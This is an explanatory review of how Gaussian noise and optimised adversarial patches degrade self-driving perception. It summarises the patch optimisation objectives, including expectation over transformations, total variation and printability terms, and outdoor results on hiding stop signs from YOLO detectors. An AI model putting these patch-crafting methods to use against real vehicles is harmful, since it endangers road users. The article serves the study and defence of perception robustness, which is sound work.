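# Adversarial patches and Gaussian noise in self-driving perception, and how far sensor filtering and cautious planning help

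## What does a self-driving car's perception do, and what are patches and Gaussian noise?

A self-driving car steers, accelerates and brakes with little or no help from a person. It has cameras, often radar, and sometimes LiDAR, which measures distance by timing the return of light pulses. The perception stack is the software that turns data from these sensors into a list of objects, lanes and distances. Much of it consists of neural networks, programs whose behaviour comes from training on examples. These networks can fail on images that a human driver would easily understand.

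Gaussian noise and adversarial patches can both cause such failures. Gaussian noise is random speckle over the whole image, while an adversarial patch is a printed or displayed pattern computed to make the network err. A wrong label in one image does harm only if it leads the car to do something dangerous, such as run a stop sign or hit the vehicle ahead, and several other pieces of software run between the network's output and the car's braking.

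### From a camera frame to the brakes

A camera frame is a grid of pixels, each holding three numbers from 0 to 255 for red, green and blue. The detector, a neural network, takes in the frame and outputs boxes, each with a label such as "stop sign" and a confidence score. The software discards boxes that score below a threshold. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) sorts detectors into one-stage designs such as YOLO, which are usually faster, and two-stage designs such as Faster R-CNN, which are usually more accurate.

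The tracker then links detections across frames. A common type uses a Kalman filter, which predicts where each known object should appear in the new frame and takes a weighted average of the prediction and the new detection. Trackers typically start tracking an object only after several detections and drop it only after several consecutive misses, so a single missed or false detection usually doesn't affect later stages.

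The planner uses the tracked objects, the car's own position and a forecast of how other road users will move to choose a trajectory, such as a smooth stop at a line. The controller converts that trajectory into throttle, brake and steering commands. Wang and colleagues' pipeline used the planner from Apollo, the driving software of the Chinese company Baidu. A PID controller set the speed by correcting for the current error, the accumulated past error and the error's rate of change. A Stanley controller steered according to the car's sideways offset and heading error. Neither controller receives the image, so if the stop sign is missing from the planner's list, the speed controller will keep the car at 30 mph past the sign.

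The perception stage can use LiDAR and radar alongside the camera. Radar monitors the position of nearby vehicles, LiDAR measures distances and road boundaries, and the camera reads signs and traffic lights, according to Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems*. Combining these sources is called sensor fusion. Steering typically relies on camera images, while speed control can also draw on radar and LiDAR, as Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues (2024) note in *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles*. Some cars rely on cameras alone. Tesla, for example, deliberately leaves out LiDAR and radar, as Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri (2025) point out in *Securing (vision-based) autonomous systems*, so no other type of ranging sensor can reveal a camera error.

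This chain of separate modules is one way to build the software. An end-to-end design uses a single network to go from sensor data towards driving commands, with no separate detector or tracker to inspect. *SoK* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2022), a survey of attacks on driving software, described the modular design as predominant in industry and end-to-end networks as demonstrations. By 2025, Lopez Pellicer and colleagues were describing an industry trend towards end-to-end systems, so a finding about what trackers absorb may not apply to newer cars.

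### Who is driving

SAE International, a standards body, grades driving automation from Level 0 (none) to Level 5 (everywhere, in all conditions). The most important distinction here is between Levels 2 and 3. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the person behind the wheel is still the driver and must supervise constantly, even with feet off the pedals, according to PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a handout on the SAE scale. Shen and colleagues gave Tesla Autopilot and Cadillac's Super Cruise as examples. At Level 3, the person may stop watching but must take over when the system requests it. A Level 4 car, such as a driverless taxi, needs no driver within a limited area or set of conditions.

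The same perception error can therefore have different consequences. In a Level 2 car, an attentive human may notice the stop sign and brake, but in a driverless taxi the vehicle's own systems have to catch the mistake.

Many cars also have automatic emergency braking (AEB), which brakes when a collision is close. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) allows such crash-avoidance features at any level, and treats crash avoidance as part of the system's job from Level 3 upwards. AEB commonly uses the time to collision, which is the distance to the object ahead divided by the closing speed. For example, a car 30 metres behind another and gaining on it at 10 metres per second has a time to collision of 3 seconds.

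How much protection AEB adds depends on where its distance reading comes from. In some cars the reading comes from a separate sensor, and in others it comes from the same network whose output a patch may already have corrupted. Some cars also switch AEB off while driver assistance is on. Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025) simulated this case in *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*.

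### The two disturbances

Gaussian noise adds a random number to every value in the image:

x′ = x + ε, with ε drawn from N(0, σ²)

Here x is the clean image, x′ is the noisy one, and N(0, σ²) is the bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation σ. With σ = 25 on the 0-to-255 scale, about two thirds of the pixel values change by less than 25, and roughly one in twenty changes by more than 50. The same formula works for a LiDAR distance or any other measurement.

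Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) explain in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* that Gaussian noise can appear in low light. It simplifies what a camera does in the dark, because they list shot noise, which comes from the discrete nature of light, as a separate corruption. Some authors class Gaussian noise as an "adversarial attack". Chen, Wang and colleagues do so, but they add that nobody optimises it against the model.

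An adversarial patch leaves most of the image alone and replaces one region completely. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, set out the method. Most earlier attacks had changed each pixel by a small amount, to keep the change hard to notice. Brown and colleagues dropped that restriction and accepted a pattern in plain view. In symbols:

x′ = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ p

The mask m equals 1 inside the patch and 0 outside it, p is the pattern, and ⊙ means multiplication pixel by pixel. The attacker then looks for the pattern that maximises the model's average error:

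p* = argmax over p of E[L(f(x′), y)]

Here f is the network, y is the correct answer, and L is the loss, which grows as the network's output moves away from y. E is the average over many images and many positions, sizes and angles of the patch, so that one printout works from more than one viewpoint. Brown and colleagues used a targeted version, which maximises the probability of a label the attacker picked in advance ("toaster" in their demonstration).

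A hiding attack stops the system from detecting a real object, and an appearing attack makes it detect something that isn't there. A patch on the back of a vehicle can also make the system misjudge the distance to that vehicle while still detecting it.

### Average case and worst case

The deepest difference between the two disturbances is that noise has no aim. Hendrycks and Dietterich express this with two measures of robustness. For random corruptions c, which occur with some frequency C in the world, they take an average of the network's accuracy:

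E over c ∼ C of [P(f(c(x)) = y)]

For an adversary they take a minimum, the accuracy under the most damaging change δ whose size stays below a budget b:

min over ‖δ‖ < b of P(f(x + δ) = y)

A patch attack is limited by a mask instead of a size budget. The attacker may change the pixels inside the mask as much as a printer allows, but may not change any outside it.

Fawzi (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, started from the observation, already familiar then, that image classifiers that fail under worst-case changes can be fairly robust to random ones. Some arithmetic helps explain this. An image with a million values is a point in a space of a million dimensions. Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ moves that point a total distance of about σ × √1,000,000, or 1,000σ. But it moves the point only about σ along the direction in which the network's error rises fastest, because the noise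 is spread across all the dimensions. A change of the same total length found by searching for the worst case puts all 1,000σ into that harmful direction.

The calculation assumes that the error grows roughly linearly, but in real networks it curves, and Fawzi's bounds depend on that curvature. A patch also can't use most of the million dimensions, because it changes only the pixels inside its mask. Still, the calculation explains why a good score under noise is very little evidence of how a network handles patches.

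A patch does not always do more damage than noise. Strong noise degrades the entire frame, while a patch optimised for a different network, or printed badly, may do nothing. The two also require different evidence. An engineer can estimate how often a camera encounters noise of each strength and use those frequencies to calculate an average effect. Patches have no natural frequency, so it is more useful to ask what the attacker knows and can physically reach.

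### What the attacker knows, and where the test takes place

In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the model. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes this as a very strong assumption, used mainly to test a system against the worst case. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the model's internals but may be able to submit inputs and see the outputs. In a transfer attack, the attacker optimises the patch on a substitute model and then tries it on the real one, which avoids the need to know the real model's internals. An attacker can realistically gain white-box knowledge of a car's model by renting or buying the same vehicle and reverse-engineering it, or by reading the code if the software is open.

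*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one constructed after the defence is completely specified, using knowledge of that defence. Suppose a car blurs every frame before detection. An ordinary patch may lose the fine detail that made it work, but an adaptive attacker includes the blur in the optimisation and searches for a coarser pattern that survives it. Stopping existing patches is therefore a much easier test for a filter than stopping adaptive ones. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues call adaptive attacks the de facto standard for evaluating defences, and stress that nobody can automate them, because each defence needs an attack tuned to it.

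Researchers also choose between digital and physical attacks. A digital attack edits the pixels after the camera has captured them, which on a real car would require breaking into the software. Many experiments paste a patch into stored images because it is convenient. A physical attack puts the pattern on a sign, the road surface or the back of a vehicle, where it has to still work despite the effects of printing and changes in light, distance and viewing angle.

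In an open-loop test, the researcher plays recorded frames to the model and scores its output, which doesn't affect the next frame. In a closed-loop test, the car's actions change what its sensors receive next. If the car brakes, it approaches a sign more slowly and the detector has more frames in which to detect it. If the car drifts sideways, the next frame may be harder to interpret. Closed-loop tests can use a real vehicle or a simulator. Some simulator studies skip the patch and write a typical error directly into the perception output, which isolates the driving response but assumes that a patch would produce that error.

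### The test platforms

The experiments often use YOLO, OpenPilot, CARLA and MetaDrive. YOLO ("You Only Look Once") is a family of one-stage detectors that includes YOLOv3 and YOLOv8. It detects objects but does not drive the car. OpenPilot is open-source Level 2 software from Comma.ai that runs on the company's own camera hardware and supports more than 300 vehicle models. Its main network, Supercombo, takes camera images and predicts lane lines, the distance to the vehicle ahead and a path for the car, which makes it similar to the end-to-end designs. CARLA and MetaDrive are driving simulators. Comma.ai uses MetaDrive as the official simulator for OpenPilot. Chen, Xiao and colleagues chose not to use CARLA because its Python environment was incompatible with their version of OpenPilot.

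### One approach to a stop sign

Detector studies usually report recall, mAP50 and the attack success rate. Recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds. mAP50 also takes account of false alarms. It counts a predicted box as correct if its overlap with the true box is at least half of the total area the two boxes cover. Lowering the detector's confidence threshold usually raises recall and lowers precision, the share of predictions that are correct. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall, and mAP50 is the mean of average precision over all object classes. The attack success rate is the share of frames, or of whole trials, in which the attack has its intended effect, and it is hard to interpret without knowing which was counted. Driving studies report a collision rate or a violation rate, which is the share of runs that end in a crash or a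 broken traffic rule.

An invented example shows how much these numbers can differ. A car approaches a stop sign at 12 metres per second (27 mph) with a camera that takes 20 frames a second, so it covers 0.6 metres per frame. It brakes at 3 metres per second squared and needs 12² ÷ (2 × 3) = 24 metres to stop. The planner starts braking 24 metres from the stop line if the tracker lists a stop sign. The tracker lists a sign after three detections in a row and drops it after ten misses in a row. The tester scores the 60 frames the camera takes between 60 and 24 metres from the line.

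A patch on the sign hides it from the detector for the first 40 of 60 frames. The detector then finds the sign in 15 of the last 20 frames, and in every frame after those 60. Recall is 15 out of 60, or 25%. With no false alarms and only one class, mAP50 is also about 25%, and the attack succeeds in 75% of frames. But the tracker gets its three detections in a row at about 34 metres, ten metres before the car has to brake, and the car stops at the line in all ten repeats.

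If the 15 detections all come at the start of the approach and the patch hides the sign from then on, the tracker lists the sign early but drops it at 45 metres, so the planner has no sign to brake for.

| Measure | Sign found only late | Sign found only early |
|---|---|---|
| mAP50 | about 25% | about 25% |
| Recall | 25% | 25% |
| Attack success rate, by frame | 75% | 75% |
| Violation rate, ten runs | 0% | 100% |

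The detector scores are the same in both columns because they don't depend on when the misses happen. The outcome would differ from both columns if the misses were scattered. If each frame had an independent 25% chance of a detection, three detections in a row would occur in only about half of the approaches.

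## How much does Gaussian noise harm perception?

Gaussian noise usually does far less damage than an optimised change of the same size. Strong noise can still reduce a camera-only detector's accuracy by more than half, and noise on LiDAR points lowers detection scores too. How much these results apply to real cars depends on how closely the artificial noise resembles real sensor faults.

### Why random changes mostly cancel

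The earlier comparison between noise and a worst-case change gave both the same total length. It is also possible to compare them by letting every pixel value change by the same typical amount, ε. Suppose a detector's score for "stop sign" is w·x, meaning that the detector multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results. Random changes push some of these terms up and others down, so the score typically shifts by only about

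ε‖w‖₂ = ε √(w₁² + w₂² + … + wₙ²)

An attacker who knows the weights can choose the direction of each change so that every term falls. Nothing cancels, and the score drops by

ε‖w‖₁ = ε (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

If all the weights have the same size, the worst-case shift is √n times the random shift. A 640×640 colour image has 1,228,800 values, so the ratio is about 1,100.

The ratio is largest when all the weights are equal, so if only 10,000 values affect the score, it is at most 100. With changes still limited to ε, a patch has less effect than an attack on the whole image because it covers only part of the frame. With equal weights, a worst-case patch over 1% of the image would shift the score about 11 times as much as noise over the whole image. A real patch isn't limited to changes of ε and can turn a white pixel black.

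Real detectors aren't linear, but noise can still affect them far less than an optimised attack does. In tests on OpenPilot by Chen, Wang and colleagues, noise moved the estimated distance to the vehicle ahead by 0.30 metres, compared with 34.45 metres for an optimised attack.

### Why noise still hurts

Noise is harder to average out for distant objects because they cover fewer pixels. Averaging n pixels reduces the noise from σ to σ/√n. With σ = 25, the average brightness of a nearby pedestrian who fills 50×200 pixels is uncertain by only 0.25, while that of a distant pedestrian who fills 5×20 pixels is uncertain by 2.5. A neural network does much more than average, but it also has less data to work with when an object is distant.

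In *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019) applied a wide range of image corruptions to COCO, a set of everyday photographs, and Cityscapes, a set of street scenes with many small objects. The detector Faster R-CNN kept about 50% of its accuracy on clean images for COCO but only 33% for Cityscapes. Object size may not explain the whole gap, because the two datasets also differ in other ways.

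People are also harder to detect than cars even without noise. In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026), the detector YOLO11m found 76% of the cars and 55% of the people in clear-weather driving images.

Noise also destroys fine texture but leaves large outlines visible, which is a problem because networks trained on clean images tend to rely on texture. Michaelis and colleagues tried to reduce this reliance by repainting copies of the training images with textures from random paintings, so that texture became a poor guide to what an object was. Training Faster R-CNN on the original and repainted images together raised its score on corrupted Cityscapes images from 12.2 to 17.2 and hardly changed its score on clean images, which went from 36.4 to 36.3.

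### Corruption benchmarks for cameras

Michaelis and colleagues adapted the 15 corruptions that Hendrycks and Dietterich had designed for image classifiers, each at five levels of severity. The corruptions include types of noise, blur, weather and digital effects such as compression. The benchmark's rules forbid training on any of the 15 because it is meant to measure how a detector copes with corruptions it has not seen.

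The best-known result, a fall from 36.4 to 12.2 on Cityscapes, is an average over all 15 corruptions and all five severities, so it does not measure the effect of noise alone. The score is also stricter than mAP50 because it averages precision over required overlaps from 50% to 95%.

On surveillance camera images in *OD-VIRAT* (2025), Gaussian noise alone, at the highest severity, cut the accuracy of the detector RetinaNet to about a third of its original value. *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026) tested four newer detectors, YOLOv9, YOLOv10, YOLOv11 and RT-DETR, on COCO photographs with mixed corruptions. All four lost accuracy steadily as severity rose.

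### LiDAR and sensor fusion

A self-driving car needs to know where an object is on the road as well as in the image, so a 3D detector outputs a box with a position, size and direction in space. Dong, Kang and colleagues (2023) tested 24 such detectors under 27 corruptions at five severities in *Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Object Detection to Common Corruptions in Autonomous Driving*. They applied Gaussian noise to camera pixels and to the coordinates of LiDAR points in separate tests.

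*Towards robust multimodal 3D object detection via visual foundation models* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same benchmark to test RoboDistill, a detector whose camera branch builds on a large pretrained image model. The table gives mAP on the nuScenes dataset, averaged over the five severities. This version of mAP matches detections to real objects by the distance between their centres on the ground, so the scores are not comparable with those on Cityscapes.

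| Detector | Sensors | Clean | Camera noise | LiDAR noise | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFormer | Camera | 41.65 | 15.04 | – | Dong and colleagues |
| CenterPoint | LiDAR | 59.28 | – | 45.79 | Dong and colleagues |
| BEVFusion | Both | 68.45 | 64.44 | 60.64 | Dong and colleagues |
| RoboDistill | Camera | 53.27 | 49.98 | – | Song and colleagues |
| RoboDistill | LiDAR | 65.08 | – | 59.81 | Song and colleagues |
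| RoboDistill | Both | 70.52 | 67.90 | 59.90 | Song and colleagues |

Camera noise lowered the score of the camera-only BEVFormer by 64%, but lowered the score of BEVFusion, which also uses LiDAR, by only 6%. Both fusion detectors in the table lost more from LiDAR noise than from camera noise, presumably because they depend on LiDAR for position. But FUTR3D, another fusion detector in the study, lost more from camera noise, which lowered its score from 64.17 to 54.96, than from LiDAR noise, which lowered it to 58.94.

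A fusion detector loses some of this protection when noise affects both sensors at once. Dong and colleagues tested this on KITTI, another driving dataset, and the fusion detector Focals Conv did worse than detectors that used LiDAR alone. Darkness adds noise to the camera image without disturbing the LiDAR in the same way, but a hard knock or heavy snow could affect both.

RoboDistill's camera-only version lost 6% of its score, much less than BEVFormer did, after Song and colleagues pretrained its image network on all of the benchmark's corruption types at all five severities. The result shows that a detector can learn to handle noise its designers expected, but it is much weaker evidence about unfamiliar noise. In earlier experiments that Michaelis and colleagues cite, training on one type of distortion did not help with others.

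Recent results also differ on how well fusion works. According to the survey *Progressive Bird's Eye View Perception for Safety-Critical Autonomous Driving* (2025), noise reduced the camera-only detector BEVDet to 3.3% mAP, while BEVFusion lost less than 10% of its score across various corruptions. Yet in *RESBev* (2026), noise lowered BEVFusion's score from 70.9 to 53.14, a loss of 25%. Different test methods could explain this. *Repair Before You Fuse* (2026) warns that benchmarks differ in how they generate corruptions, define severity levels and score models, and in which trained version of a model they use. It is therefore much safer to compare results within one benchmark than across benchmarks.

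In the *RESBev* results, the camera-only BEVFormer scored 29.97 under noise and 30.10 under a simple optimised attack, so the attack did no more damage than the noise. This does not contradict the linear calculation, which compares changes of equal size. Benchmark noise is usually easy to see, while attacks of this type usually make changes too small to notice.

### Is Gaussian noise a fair model of real faults?

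Simple Gaussian noise has the same σ across the whole image, but real camera noise depends on brightness. Light arrives as photons, and a pixel that collects N of them on average varies by about √N. A bright pixel with 10,000 photons varies by 100, or 1%, while a dark one with 100 photons varies by 10, or 10%.

This difference may not affect the network much. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) tested an image classifier, Inception v3, on Gaussian noise and on shot noise, which comes from counting photons. Averaged over five severities, its accuracy was 40.3% under Gaussian noise and 38.7% under shot noise.

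How the camera processes the noise afterwards matters far more. Its software reconstructs colours from neighbouring pixels, brightens shadows, smooths the image and often compresses it, so the errors in neighbouring pixels are no longer independent. Ford and colleagues trained a version of Inception v3 on images with Gaussian noise, which raised its accuracy under such noise from 40.3% to 67.5%. On noisy images saved as JPEG files, its accuracy fell back to 40.3%. At the highest severity, compression reduced it from 57% to 10%, even though a person can hardly tell the compressed image from the uncompressed one. Training on simple Gaussian noise may therefore give little protection against the noise that reaches a car's detector.

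Processing can also make noise less harmful. In tests described in *YOLO Object Detectors for Robotics* (2026), noise did less damage when added before the image was shrunk rather than after, seemingly because shrinking averaged some of it away. However, the two tests used different image sets, and the set with the milder losses had simpler scenes, which may explain part of the difference.

Unlike noise, rain, fog and glare have structure. Michaelis and colleagues found that the total change in pixel values was a poor guide to the harm done. Fog changes many pixels but leaves local shapes intact, while impulse noise, which replaces scattered pixels with extreme values, does severe damage by changing only a few.

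Training a model to resist noise can make it less accurate in fog. In tests by Ford and colleagues, noise training made Inception v3 more resistant to noise but lowered its accuracy in fog from 60.0% to 54.0% and on low-contrast images from 45.2% to 39.0%. Testing only with Gaussian noise would have shown the improvement and missed these losses.

Results on photographs of real bad weather are less alarming, although the weather is often mild. Michaelis and colleagues trained Faster R-CNN on clear-weather driving images and found almost no loss in rain (27.8 to 27.6), but many of the "rainy" images showed only wet roads. The loss in snow was moderate (27.8 to 23.6). A detector trained on daytime images dropped from 30.0 to 21.5 at night. Sensor noise is strongest at night, but headlights and deep shadows also change the scene, so this drop doesn't measure noise alone.

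Dong and colleagues accept that a gap remains between artificial and real corruptions. They compared their simulated weather with real data and found that detectors performed consistently on both. This gives the benchmark some support, but the check did not cover the noise tests.

Gaussian noise can also differ from rain or glare in how long it hides the same part of the image. If the noise is new in every frame, a detector that misses a pedestrian in one frame may find her in the next, and the tracker can fill in the missed frame. A raindrop on the lens or glare from a low sun can obscure the same area for seconds. Most of these benchmarks score frames one at a time, so they can't measure this difference. *DRIVE-C* (Aher, 2026) offers one way to study it, with 600 clips made by applying 12 camera faults at five severities to ten driving videos.

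### Noise on LiDAR points

Gaussian noise is a plausible model for one LiDAR fault, the small error in each measured distance. In tests by Dong and colleagues on KITTI, it lowered the car-detection score of PV-RCNN, a LiDAR-only detector, from 84.39 to 65.11. But errors that move many points together can be far worse.

A car moves while its LiDAR completes a scan, so software corrects the position of each point using an estimate of the car's motion. When Dong and colleagues added small Gaussian errors to that estimate, CenterPoint's score on nuScenes fell from 59.28 to 11.02, compared with 45.79 when each point had its own random error. Independent errors blur a car's outline but partly cancel over its many points. An error in the motion estimate doesn't cancel because it shifts or rotates the points together. TransFusion also uses camera images, but its score still fell from 66.38 to 9.01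 in the same test.

### Does an error under noise imply an adversarial one?

Ford and colleagues argue that noise and optimised attacks are closely linked problems. In the space of possible images, a boundary separates the images a classifier labels correctly from those it gets wrong. Noise sometimes pushes an image across that boundary by chance, while an adversary looks for the nearest point on the other side.

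For a linear classifier the boundary is flat, and the error rate under noise fixes its distance from the clean image exactly:

d = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ)

Here μ is the error rate under noise with standard deviation σ, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. If the classifier gets 1% of noisy images wrong at σ = 0.1, then Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33 and the nearest error is 0.1 × 2.33 = 0.23 away from the clean image. For a small image with 3,072 values, a typical noisy copy is 0.1 × √3,072 = 5.54 away. The nearest error is therefore more than 20 times closer than a typical noisy copy, even though the classifier gets 99% of noisy images right.

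A neural network's boundary isn't flat, so Ford and colleagues tested whether the formula still held. For each image, they measured the noise level that produced 1% errors, then used an optimised attack to search for the nearest error. Most results were close to the flat-boundary prediction. They also used a theorem that holds for a boundary of any shape. It states that if the error rate μ is below one half, at least half of the noisy images lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. The theorem applies to noisy images, so it doesn't guarantee an error near the clean image.

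Ford and colleagues found that several published defences against small adversarial changes, which had already turned out not to work, also failed to improve accuracy under Gaussian noise. A noise test is quick to run and might have exposed these defences sooner. The link between Gaussian noise and small adversarial changes also helps explain why some defences add noise on purpose.

This argument applies much less to patches. The nearby errors it relies on come from tiny changes spread over the whole image, and their existence doesn't show that a pattern confined to a stop sign could cause an error. These changes are also digital. *Towards Robust Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Modas, Sanchez-Matilla et al., 2020) leaves digital attacks out of its survey because an attacker who can make them already has access to the car's system.

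Removing the nearby errors would not stop a patch either. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1, and a patch covering 1% of a 640×640 image changes each of the 12,288 values inside it by 0.5. The patch moves the image a distance of 0.5 × √12,288, or about 55, which is roughly 240 times the distance of 0.23 in the example above. A network could therefore be safe against every change smaller than 1 and still fail on this patch.

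### From noisy sensors to driving decisions

Most of this evidence measures only detection. According to *Lost in Fog* (2026), how natural sensor faults affect a driving model's reasoning and lead to errors is unexplored. Results also depend on how driving is measured. In *RoboDriveVLM* (2025), the end-to-end models UniAD and VAD kept their planned paths fairly accurate under sensor corruption but did poorly on collision measures. A path with a small average error can still cause a collision with another vehicle.

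*Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) includes a closed-loop test of five end-to-end models under Gaussian noise at the highest severity. Letting the models adjust to the noisy images as they drove raised all five driving scores, which combine progress along the route with penalties for infractions. However, the test had only ten routes, and where several settings were available, the paper reports the one with the best score after adjustment, which favours the method.

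Noise can also make a car too cautious to move. In *Robustness Verification of a Reinforcement Learning-based Agent for Automated Car Parking*, Bellotti, Berta and colleagues studied a neural network that parks an Audi in the CARLA simulator. The network had learned by trial and error, with penalties for collisions, and parked successfully 96% of the time. Its main input was 61 LiDAR distances, and it used no camera images.

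Bellotti and colleagues picked three moments at which a wrong move could cause a crash and defined two dangerous outputs for each, such as strong acceleration while steering hard left between two parked cars. They used Marabou, a verification tool, to check mathematically whether the network would produce these outputs. With clean readings, the network never did. They then added Gaussian noise and repeated each test 1,000 times. For the hard left turn, up to 11% of the results were dangerous.

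Beyond a certain noise level, the danger generally declined again because the car stayed still more often. Bellotti and colleagues suggest that the network had learned from collision penalties to move only when it was safe, even though its training included no such noise. The strongest noise may instead have pushed the readings outside the range used in training, where the network happened to respond with a low throttle. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

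"Verification" is also too strong a word for these checks, which covered only particular sensor readings. Bellotti and colleagues left proofs over whole ranges of readings to future work. They looked at single decisions from three moments in successful parking runs, so 11% is not a crash rate. Stopping is a safe response in a car park, where the system can ask the driver to take over, but stopping in a motorway lane creates a new hazard.

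## How does a printed patch hide a sign, a pedestrian or a distance?

A patch hides a stop sign by lowering the detector's score for every box that could contain the sign. The same method can make a detector report a sign that isn't there, or make a driving system misjudge the distance to the vehicle ahead. In some outdoor tests, printed patches fooled the detector in more than half of the video frames. Patches can lose much of their effect when the light or the distance changes, or when they are used against a model other than the one the attacker designed them for.

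### What the attacker optimises

The original patch by Brown and colleagues only had to raise the probability of one label, averaged over many images and positions. A sticker for a real sign also has to survive a printer and a moving camera. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, adapted RP2 (Robust Physical Perturbations), an earlier attack on image classifiers. They searched for the pattern δ that minimises

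λ TV(M·δ) + NPS(M·δ) + E over i of [J(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M·δ))]

The mask M covered either the whole face of the sign, for a poster, or only two horizontal bars, for stickers.

In this attack, the loss J is the highest stop-sign probability in any box. YOLO v2, the target detector, divides the image into a 19 × 19 grid and predicts five boxes per cell, 1,805 in total. The detector finds the sign if even one box scores above the threshold, so the attacker has to lower the highest score, not the average.

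E averages over scenes xᵢ that show the sign in different places and at different angles. Tᵢ moves and turns the pattern to keep it in place on the sign. In early trials by Eykholt and colleagues, the patterns failed when the sign moved to another part of the image.

Zhang (2024), in *Adversarial Machine Learning and Defenses for Automated and Connected Vehicles*, measured how much this averaging helps against a newer detector, YOLOv5. A patch optimised without any variation hid the sign completely in one still image. In the CARLA simulator, YOLOv5's mean confidence in the plain sign was 0.657. The same patch lowered it only to 0.401, and a patch of random noise lowered it almost as much, to 0.441. When Zhang varied the angle, size and colours during the optimisation, the patch lowered confidence to 0.203.

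The non-printability score (NPS) penalises colours that a printer can't reproduce. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2018) dealt with the same problem in *Seeing isn't Believing* by limiting colour saturation, because they found that printers usually reproduce muted colours more faithfully.

TV, the total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, and λ sets how much this term counts:

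TV(p) = Σ (|p(i+1, j) − p(i, j)| + |p(i, j+1) − p(i, j)|)

In a square of 10 × 10 pixels, each either 0 or 1, a checkerboard has a total variation of 180 because all 180 pairs of neighbours differ, while a pattern with one black half and one white half has a total variation of only 10. The term therefore favours large, smooth shapes, which a camera can still pick up from far away. If the camera has a focal length of 1,000 pixels, one centimetre of the sign covers 2 pixels at a distance of 5 metres but only 0.4 of a pixel at 25 metres, so details that small blur together.

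### Why a small region can be enough

Brown and colleagues photographed a banana on a table, and the classifier VGG16 labelled the photo "banana" with 97% confidence. When they put their printed patch on the table, the label became "toaster" with 99% confidence, although the banana was still in view. They argue that a classifier has to give one label to an image with several objects, so it learns to pick the most salient one. Optimising the patch produces a pattern that is much more salient to the network than any real object. A picture of an actual toaster worked far less well than the patch.

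Suppose, as a simplification, that a classifier adds up evidence from 100 regions of the image. The banana fills 20 regions and each gives one unit of evidence for "banana", for a total of 20. The patch fills only 5 regions, but the attacker has tuned it until each gives 6 units for "toaster", for a total of 30. Ordinary objects rarely produce values this high, but a standard network doesn't cap what one region can contribute.

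Hiding a sign from a detector is a different task. The detector scores each box separately, so the patch only has to outweigh the rest of the sign, not the whole street scene. YOLO v2 scores a box by multiplying its confidence that the box contains any object by the probability of the label, and a patch can lower either number. If both are 0.9, the score is 0.81. If the patch lowers the confidence to 0.1, the score falls to 0.09, which is below the threshold of 0.1 that Eykholt and colleagues used, even if the network would still label the contents "stop sign". Lowering the label's probability works too. In most of Zhang's successful still-image tests, YOLOv5 still drew a box around the sign but labelled it a cake.

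The patch's size still affects how well it hides a sign. Zhang's full patch was 100 pixels wide on the sign's surface. In sunny conditions, YOLOv5's confidence was 0.433 with a 64-pixel-wide version and 0.614 with a 32-pixel-wide one, close to the 0.657 for a plain sign.

A sign's surroundings also affect detection. Zhao and colleagues found that detectors were more likely to recognise an altered stop sign if it stood on a pole in an outdoor scene. They therefore optimised their stickers on signs in realistic street images, so that the pattern would also counteract the effect of this context.

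### The first attacks on stop signs

The early stop-sign attacks targeted classifiers, which label an image that shows mainly the sign. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) tested two detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the published images and videos of those signs. Both detected every altered sign in the images, and in the videos they detected the altered signs about as well as real ones. According to *Making an Invisibility Cloak* (2019), many people believed detectors were naturally robust because they combine thousands of overlapping predictions and real scenes vary in lighting and texture.

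Eykholt and colleagues showed that this robustness largely disappeared once the attacker optimised against the detector itself. They filmed a real stop sign from 30 feet (9 metres) away until it left the camera's view, then ran the detector on the video. Outdoors, YOLO v2 missed the sign with the two stickers in 146 of 230 frames, or 63.5%. Their tables don't include the miss rate for an unaltered sign, so the stickers may not have caused some of those misses.

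Zhao and colleagues extended the attack's range to 25 metres against YOLO v3. They added a term to the loss that disturbs the network's internal features as well as its final output. Their stickers covered 20% to 25% of the sign, which they filmed with two phones on sunny and cloudy days.

| Attack outdoors | Detector | Attacker's knowledge | Distance | Frames with sign missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
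| Eykholt and colleagues, stickers | YOLO v2 | White-box | Up to 9 m | 63.5% |
| Eykholt and colleagues, stickers | Faster R-CNN | Transfer | Up to 9 m | 18.9% |
| Eykholt and colleagues, poster | YOLO v2 | White-box | Up to 9 m | 72.5% |
| Eykholt and colleagues, poster | Faster R-CNN | Transfer | Up to 9 m | 40.2% |
| Zhao and colleagues, seen head-on | YOLO v3 | White-box | 5–25 m | 60% |
| Zhao and colleagues, seen from 60° | YOLO v3 | White-box | 5–25 m | 83% |

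Zhao and colleagues' 60% result for a head-on view is probably their most relevant to a car in its lane, because a roadside sign is nearly straight ahead until the car gets close. It is well below their headline figure of up to 92.4%.

All of these percentages are shares of frames, not of drives. Eykholt and colleagues tested only the detector and left open whether the attack would work on a complete driving system.

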